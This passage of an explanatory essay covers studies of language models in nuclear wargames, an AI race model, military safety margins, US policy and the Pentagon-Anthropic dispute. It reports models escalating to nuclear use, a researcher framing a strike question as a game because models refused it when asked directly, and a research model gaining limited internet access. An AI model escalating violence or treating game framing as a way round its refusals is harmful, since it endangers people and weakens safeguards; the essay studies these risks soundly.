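|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike on the ladder, so a model that only made the threat also counts as having passed the tactical level. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made this threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

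No model ever withdrew or chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, including threats.

Some of the worst outcomes were accidents that Payne had built into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a hint, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the affected player learned that the change was accidental. With a 10% chance each time, a model that chose nuclear options for ten turns would have a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of games.

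All-out nuclear war occurred three times, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in another, and the program raised both to an attack on the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2's 14% in the table therefore consists entirely of accidents, although a series of tactical nuclear strikes was already an extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

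### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of these games ended in an outright win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It usually held back in open-ended games while its opponents took territory. In games with deadlines, it always escalated to at least the tactical level, which some opponents did not anticipate because they had learned to expect restraint.

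These are small numbers. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random over its twelve games, there would still have been about a 3% chance that none came in an open-ended game. The bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one game with a deadline, the models read in their instructions that whichever side struck first would probably survive. In another, they read about the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, and then that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough to suggest that the deadline mattered.

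Payne's explanation is that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not forbid it, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome the reluctance. The game's rules suggest a simpler explanation. In an open-ended game, a nuclear strike invites retaliation on the next turn, but the last turn before a deadline has no next turn, so a player that is behind has little to lose by escalating. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by almost four points at turn 11. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, which required a five-point lead, so the balance must have swung by about nine points within two turns. Real wars do not end at a set time, and the survivors would have to live with the consequences.

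Both explanations could be true, and Payne's advice applies either way. A model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in another, so testers should try it with and without time pressure.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

With only 21 games, it is hard to tell a model's habits from chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead uses thousands of separate questions. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by varying which real country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each question to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures what models tend to recommend, not how good their judgement is.

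| Type of decision | Scenarios | What the models recommended | Questions with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 76 | A nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 25 | From 59% cooperation (ERNIE) to 28% (GLM) | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another country's nuclear programme | 25 | Mostly moderate intervention; Claude recommended none in 48% of answers | 63% |
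| Whether to acquire nuclear weapons | 25 | Against it in at least 99% of answers | 99% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers in the first row were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. This looks very different from Payne's 95%, but part of the difference comes from counting answers in one study and games in the other. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently in each decision, would do so at least once in about 47% of such games:

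1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

A small risk in each decision can therefore add up to a large one over a long crisis. This accumulation does not explain the whole gap, though, so the games probably also made the models more likely to use nuclear weapons.

A model's behaviour in one type of decision is a poor predictor of its behaviour in others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Some of those refusals may only reflect the limited choice of answers. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

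In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when North Korea had to decide, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a model that predicts nuclear threats from North Korea could also lead another government it advises to misread North Korea's actions.

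### How much the rules decide

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, which almost never used nuclear weapons in one and almost always used them in another. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reported the highest rate, after giving nine models a single decision in a board game. Two fictional countries compete for a resource, and in the final round the model advises the only one that has nuclear weapons. Launching wins the game immediately, and the other country cannot retaliate.

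| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Separate questions about real countries | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long contest with a nuclear rival | Tactical level or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Short contest with a nuclear rival | Tactical level or higher in every game |
| Touchent | One last move, no retaliation possible | 100% of answers in English |

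The percentages measure different things, but they broadly vary with how heavily each set of rules penalizes a launch. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched even when its side was already certain to win. This is a bad sign for its moral judgement if it treated the people in the game as real, but not if it treated them as game pieces and the launch as a winning move.

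The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model launched. In the scenario where a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs. That rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37% when the instruction specified Japanese. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral cost of a strike without being prompted.

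Payne's scoring also favoured escalation. A side that conceded while its opponent stood firm lost territory, and nothing in the score rewarded both sides for ending the crisis peacefully. Those rules make the complete absence of concessions less surprising. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and one leader was unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. When Gemini, playing that leader, called its unpredictability a tool, it may have been following its instructions.

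But the rules don't fully explain the results, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without doing more than hint at using nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities and finished in 16 turns. Payne also had each model play both countries and found that its style stayed much the same. Models evidently have tendencies of their own, but one set of rules is not enough to measure them.

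### Fiction and human players

If models treat these exercises as fiction, their choices might resemble those of characters in a thriller more than the advice they would give an official. Rivera's team tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. A model might still have treated the scenario as fiction because the countries were named after colours. Touchent called the task a game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those models evidently responded differently to a game than to a direct request, so their launch rates in the game probably overstate how often they would recommend a strike to someone who asked openly.

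This is only partly reassuring. Armed forces use invented scenarios for training and planning, and an official's question in a real crisis may look much like one of these. A model that cannot tell the difference might respond to a real crisis with the advice it would give in a game.

Nobody has published results for people playing Payne's game, so it is unknown whether people would have escalated less. Payne says that Lamparth's team found models significantly more aggressive than human experts, but the team's results were more mixed. The models and experts agreed on half the actions, and the models' aggression varied with the set-up. That wargame had no nuclear options. Rivera and colleagues think that people in similar games are usually more cautious, and suggest that models may be biased by academic writing, which analyses escalation more than de-escalation.

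People are not a perfectly safe standard for judging models, since they sometimes use nuclear weapons in wargames. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which officers, officials and academics played through a crisis. Some groups could hack their opponent's nuclear command system, and in one scenario 11 to 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. RAND's human players also escalated, but did not use nuclear weapons. Because these rates come from different games, they cannot show whether models are worse than people.

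### Advice to human decision-makers

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of those decisions. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that a model will start a war by itself. They are more relevant to the advice models give, which governments already want. In 2023 the US Defense Department tested five language models on planning for a simulated conflict. By 2025, according to Elbaum and Panter, the US government was using such models to plan for different scenarios and suggest courses of action. Their example is a staff officer who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

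Inconsistent advice may be a bigger problem than aggressive advice for an officer consulting a language model. In 24% of the benchmark's questions about escalation, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five attempts and a non-nuclear option in others. The figure was 42% for DeepSeek. An officer who asked only once would not know that another attempt might have produced a different answer, and a well-written explanation could make either answer persuasive. People who already trust machines too much would be especially likely to miss the inconsistency.

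Asking a model the same question several times would reveal inconsistent answers, though it would take some time. But consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

A model can also influence a decision through the options it lists. If those options regularly include a nuclear threat, officials may come to think of such threats as normal. Jensen and colleagues raise this concern, but nobody in their study received the models' advice, so the study cannot show whether officials would follow it. The models that governments use may have special instructions, extra training and access to secret documents, any of which could make them more or less cautious than the public versions. Testing those systems with the officials who use them would give much better evidence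 than another tournament between models.

### Whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible

Leaders have little reason to give up the decision to launch, except perhaps to threaten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to two drivers heading straight at each other, where either can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether handing the launch decision to a computer would have the same effect.

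In one survey's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. Of those who read the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11% of those who read that he would decide.

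The effect was weaker in tougher tests. A second survey of about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer would have the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but they were not clearly more willing to give in. The researchers then surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who thought nuclear use almost equally likely in both cases (39.1% and 38.5%). But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

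These results suggest that automation could give a government some advantage, though probably a small one. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove, since its opponent would know it could keep a secret way to switch the system off. The threat also works only if the opponent gives in. In Payne's games, opponents did not de-escalate after three-quarters of nuclear moves, so a government that took advice from similar models might respond to an automated threat by escalating, and no human on the threatening side could then reconsider.

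## Military competition and the erosion of safety margins

Governments could find many of the faults described so far, such as a language model's inconsistent advice, by testing their systems for longer. Testing, review time, human checks and fail-safes make up a system's safety margin, which helps keep errors from causing harm. They also slow a project down, so a government that fears coming second may cut them, and its rival may do the same for the same reason. If both do, their weapons are less reliable and neither gains a lead, even if both would have preferred that neither cut anything.

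This could add to existential risk in two ways. Badly tested weapons or warning systems might fail during a crisis between nuclear powers. Competition between states might also push the companies that build the most advanced AI to take less care. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* raises this second concern with donors. Ord estimates that advanced AI poses a much larger existential risk than nuclear war does.

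### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down:

score = capability − safety

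The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

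In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the truth for AI research in 2013. If both teams take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would win about 55% of the time, but a tenth of those wins would be disasters, so its chance of winning safely would fall to 49.4%. Neither team therefore cuts its safety level, and the risk of disaster is zero.

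If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 and accepts a 25% risk of disaster. Weaker teams take greater risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The risk of disaster averages 33% across all possible capabilities.

Now suppose both capabilities are public, and that they are 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team would take almost any risk to avoid losing. By dropping all its precautions it could reach a score of 1.2, so the stronger team can afford a safety level of only 0.3 if it wants to stay ahead. It wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

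safety level of the leading team = lead ÷ enmity

If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the leader would be 1.2 ahead and could take every precaution. Knowing a rival's progress therefore makes a clear leader safer and a narrow leader more reckless. In this example the second effect is larger, so the average risk rises to 42%.

Applying the same formulas to other cases shows how far the risk depends on the starting numbers:

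| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A lower µ means that teams differ less in skill, which makes the race more dangerous because the points a team can gain by dropping its precautions, at most one, matter more. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is lower when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own, so knowing a rival's progress does not always increase the risk.

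### What the model leaves out

The result depends most on the assumption that the winner takes everything. That might be true of an AI powerful enough to give one country permanent dominance, but it describes most military AI poorly, since good targeting software is still useful to an army that gets it six months late. Armies have less reason to take risks when they lose less by coming second.

The model also assumes that less safety always means more speed, and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Engineers usually don't know the exact risk of a new technology, and people in a hurry tend to underestimate it. The model is too optimistic about weapons because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a military competition, both sides deploy what they build, and either side's system can fail. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a later model of two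 states, allows for a technology that endangers both and varies how sharply safety trades off against performance.

Finally, the teams cannot make agreements. Whether a promise would be enough depends on µ. In the two-team example with a µ of 2, where neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, a team does best by being careful if its rival is careful, so each needs only reassurance that the other will be. With a µ of 1, a team that cut its safety level to 0.9 while its rival took every precaution would raise its chance of a safe win from 50% to about 54%. Both teams would then be tempted to cheat, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

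Armstrong and colleagues show that rational competitors can race to cut safety even when they all fear disaster. They use no data, so their percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China.

### What thin margins have cost

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Several precautions were missing in the Tornado's case. A British military inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising an enemy missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats and too little on spotting false alarms. Their battery was also still waiting for communications equipment to connect it to the wider air defence network, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

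Two such mistakes within two weeks are a terrible record for a weapon that armies had used for years. They are evidence of the harm that thin safety margins cause, but not of why margins become thin, since Iraq was not competing with the United States to build better air defences.

The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, is an example of haste. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recounts that schedule pressure led its developers to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. As an illustration, if a fault showed up in one test in 50, 103 tests would have an 88% chance of finding it, but 33 tests would have only a 49% chance.

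The pressure to cut V-22 testing came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Competition is therefore only one of several reasons armed forces cut testing.

### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre denies that countries are in an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which two or more rivals must be increasing their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. The United States spent an estimated $5 billion on military AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition" over which side's organisations can make better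 use of the technology.

Scharre is right about the definition, but it is based on total defence spending, which would barely change even if military AI grew very rapidly. If AI were 1% of a defence budget and doubled in a year, that would raise total spending by only 1%. Private companies also pay for most AI development, and armed forces can adopt the results without spending much themselves.

Scharre himself argues that none of this makes safety margins secure. Countries can rush a cheap system into service as easily as an expensive one. He thinks "security dilemma" is a better name for their situation. When one state acts to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond, and everyone may end up worse off. Germany, for example, developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French progress. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. Scharre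 sees a similar danger in automation that makes fighting too fast for commanders to control, but states can cut corners on testing even if warfare doesn't change in this way.

He also worries that talk of a race helps create one. In a 2019 essay summarised by CNAS (2019), he argued that believing in a race was a greater danger than falling behind, because it would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. The rule for the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates why, if the team can be mistaken about its lead. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 1.2 ahead can take every precaution. If officials convince it that its lead is only 0.3, it will cut its safety level to 0.3, even though its rival has made no progress.

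People who want to prevent an arms race can contribute to the erosion of safety margins by talking about one. The AI researchers who signed a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pressed ahead with them. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) disputes that the United States and China are in a race and argues that it would not be worth running anyway. It points out that President Trump cancelled basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office, and that his administration later published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". Talk of a race may reflect what officials already want as much as it changes their minds, but it still gives them an argument against anyone who asks for more time.

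### Why armies want reliable weapons

An army gains nothing from a weapon that attacks the wrong target or fails in the rain. Commanders want to control their forces, and Scharre notes that military specifications often make equipment sturdier than the civilian equivalent, even when this reduces performance. The US submarine force has an extremely low accident rate because of its strict procedures, while the Soviet and Russian force has a much higher one. The two navies were rivals throughout the Cold War, so competition alone does not determine how careful an organisation is.

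These incentives favour some kinds of reliability more than others. Armies care most about whether a weapon works in ordinary fighting, and they find out quickly if it doesn't. A fault that appears only in a rare crisis may go unnoticed for years, and people in other countries would suffer much of the harm. A drone that misidentifies one target in a hundred might be useful in a war that is already under way but very dangerous on a tense border.

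Armed forces also accept accidents more readily than most employers. Accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. Nobody knows a new technology's accident rate in advance, and organisations under pressure can persuade themselves that it is low. Sociologists have partly attributed the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to this tendency.

Bureaucracy does not reliably prevent haste either, because a slow programme can still rush the stages that matter for safety. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from idea to first operational deployment, yet the US Defense Department started production before the first test flight, a decision its top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice".

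Machine learning adds to the problem because standard testing methods don't suit it well. Scharre cites a 2019 RAND assessment for Congress that found the department's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe. The department ordered a new testing framework in May 2021, but five years later its priorities had changed considerably.

### American and Chinese policy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed an AI strategy for the department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*). Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

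In the strategy's orders, Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He said in a speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review some of them, is a policy and not a law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though Hegseth did not mention the directive in the strategy.

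US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. If testers need three months to examine a model for a sensitive task, they will either miss the deadline or shorten the tests. The department might avoid the problem by using new models only for office work at first, but Hegseth's projects also include AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

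There is a reasonable case for having operators try systems early, report problems within days and receive quick updates, as Hegseth wants. For a tool that fails often and harmlessly, this may find more faults than a long laboratory test. It works much less well for a warning system, where the worst failure is rare and too harmful to be an acceptable way of finding a fault.

Later policy is more mixed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that replaced President Biden's policy on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it revokes some of Biden's restrictions. But according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*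 (2026), agencies must ensure that the systems they use are robust, steerable and controllable. A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft also lists rigorous testing. The memorandum's effect on safety depends largely on whether officials enforce these requirements when they conflict with a deadline.

The rules for autonomous weapons are changing too. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its main policy soon, with potentially radical effects. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for a more modest revision, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" covers. The definition matters for safety because a weapon outside it escapes the special review.

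On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Within about two months an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also moved to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These changes are clearer evidence of urgency than of lower standards. Faster approval need not mean less testing, since much of the delay in buying weapons is paperwork, and a single command could even collect expertise on how drones fail.

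Far less is public about China. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and in a 2021 position paper for the UN its government urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. Both documents were written for foreign readers and reveal little about how the Chinese armed forces test AI systems. An American national security commission predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. The prediction may be right, but it could encourage American officials to see their own testing as a handicap.

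The documents are therefore strong evidence that one of the two leading military powers has decided to accept more risk from AI because it believes it is in a race. They do not show that China has done the same, or that any particular weapon has become less reliable as a result.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest case of pressure on an AI developer concerns limits on military use of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy instead required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use."

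Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

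The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge called the designation unlawful retaliation and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

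On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

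Respectable arguments support the department's position. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and a supplier that could restrict a system during a war might endanger soldiers. NSPM-11 accordingly requires guarantees that no supplier can disable or alter a system in use without the government's approval. Lawful use also has limits, because the laws of war and the department's own policies still apply.

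The dispute matters for safety margins mainly as a signal to other developers. A company that keeps a restriction may lose military business, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. A competitor can win the contract by accepting the terms. But the dispute was about permitted uses, and Anthropic did not agree to test its models less or train them faster. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government will punish a developer for refusing a military demand, but only indirect evidence that military competition makes advanced AI itself less safe.

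### The talks of May 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that both governments recognise the risks, but each fears that restraint would give the other an advantage. They consider it significant that rivals are discussing how to manage a crisis involving AI, but they describe no agreement on how to manage one. The US government later announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel in September, and an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions followed in November.

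None of these commitments deals with how thoroughly either country tests its systems. Scharre suggests that governments could reassure each other by describing their testing procedures and by spending visibly on safety research, which would be harder to fake than a statement. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning that learning a rival is close behind can make a government hurry, because learning that the rival is taking its time over testing should make it easier for the government to do the same. It is difficult, however, for a government to reveal how it tests a weapon without revealing how good the weapon is.

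### Delays by AI companies

In autumn 2026 the leading American AI companies slowed down several times for safety reasons, which a simple theory of racing would not predict. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to.

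These companies compete hard, yet each accepted a delay that a rival could use. Their delays are evidence against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice. Some of the caution may be self-interested, since an accident could bring lawsuits or new laws, but that self-interest might keep safety margins from disappearing.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's lasted 11 days, and the company released a successor to the shelved model in November. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline starts only when a company releases a model to the public, so a developer can hold a model back without breaking any rule. But the Pentagon insists on having the latest models, which gives it a reason to buy from a competitor that did not wait.

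## Handing lethal decisions to machines as a precedent

The commitments that the United States and China made in 2026 were short and vague. Some researchers would still value even a modest agreement on military AI, because they expect the way governments handle autonomous weapons to shape how they handle far more capable AI. Writers give three reasons for this expectation, often without distinguishing them.

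One argument is that autonomous weapons let countries practise making the agreements they will need for more powerful AI. Another is that people who let machines decide to kill will find it hard to refuse them other decisions. A third, which has little to do with precedent, is that armed machines would give physical force to an AI that had escaped human control, or to a few people who no longer needed soldiers.

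A policy can address one concern about military AI without addressing the others. If governments allowed drones that hunt people but inspected each other's software, they would get good practice for an AI treaty. But they would also have given up the norm against letting machines decide to kill, and the drones could still be seized.

### Whether anyone has crossed a line

Aguirre thinks that letting a machine decide to take a life is a deep moral error and a terrible precedent. He wants governments to draw at least one line between the decisions AI may make and those it may not. The decision to kill is about the gravest there is, so a society that has delegated it to machines can hardly object on principle to automated prison sentences or an automated police force. It can still object that the machines are unreliable, but that objection weakens as they improve.

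If the precedent is important, it should be possible to say when someone set it. Several moments in the history of weapons with autonomous functions could qualify.

| Weapon | In use | What the machine determines | Intended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | From 1943 | Which ship's noise to follow | Ships |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun | From 1980 | When to fire at an incoming object | Missiles and aircraft |
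| Harpy drone | From the 1990s | Which radar to attack, and when | Radars |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Tested around 2010 | Whether a person is approaching; possibly whether to fire | People |
| Kargu-2 drone | Libya, 2020 | Possibly which target to attack | Soldiers and vehicles |
| Drones in Ukraine | From about 2023 | Usually the last part of the flight; sometimes the target | Vehicles and soldiers |

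A submarine crew firing a homing torpedo chose which convoy to attack, but the torpedo's microphones determined which ship it hit. German submarines had orders to dive and stay quiet after firing because the torpedo could not distinguish them from enemy ships.

The American Phalanx gun can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile under the crew's supervision, without anyone approving the shot. Phalanx guns have sometimes hit the wrong target. In 1991, one on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a decoy cloud released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target, though both crew members survived. Few people object to the gun in principle, since its usual targets are missiles and no human could react in time.

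The Israeli Harpy circles over an area for hours and dives onto any enemy radar it recognises, so whoever launches it may not know which radar it will hit, or whether the area contains one. Scharre counts it as a fully autonomous weapon. Israel sold it to several countries, including China, with little public debate about machines deciding to kill.

The evidence is weaker for weapons aimed at people. South Korea tested the SGR-A1 sentry gun on its border with North Korea. Reports differed on whether it could fire by itself, and the manufacturer said a human had to approve each shot. In 2021 a UN panel wrote that Kargu-2 drones used in Libya had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning they could attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had attacked this way or that anyone had died as a result.

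In Ukraine, a pilot usually picks the target, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the connection. Some drones apparently need less human control. *New Scientist* reported in 2023 that the Ukrainian makers of the Saker Scout said the drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searched for and chose its own targets. These claims come from a company with a product to sell and an intelligence service describing its enemy, but they fit the incentive to build drones that keep working when radio links are jammed.

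International bodies now treat such weapons as real. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, called them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In a joint appeal that August, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the heads of the UN and the ICRC said a race toward greater autonomy was "already well underway".

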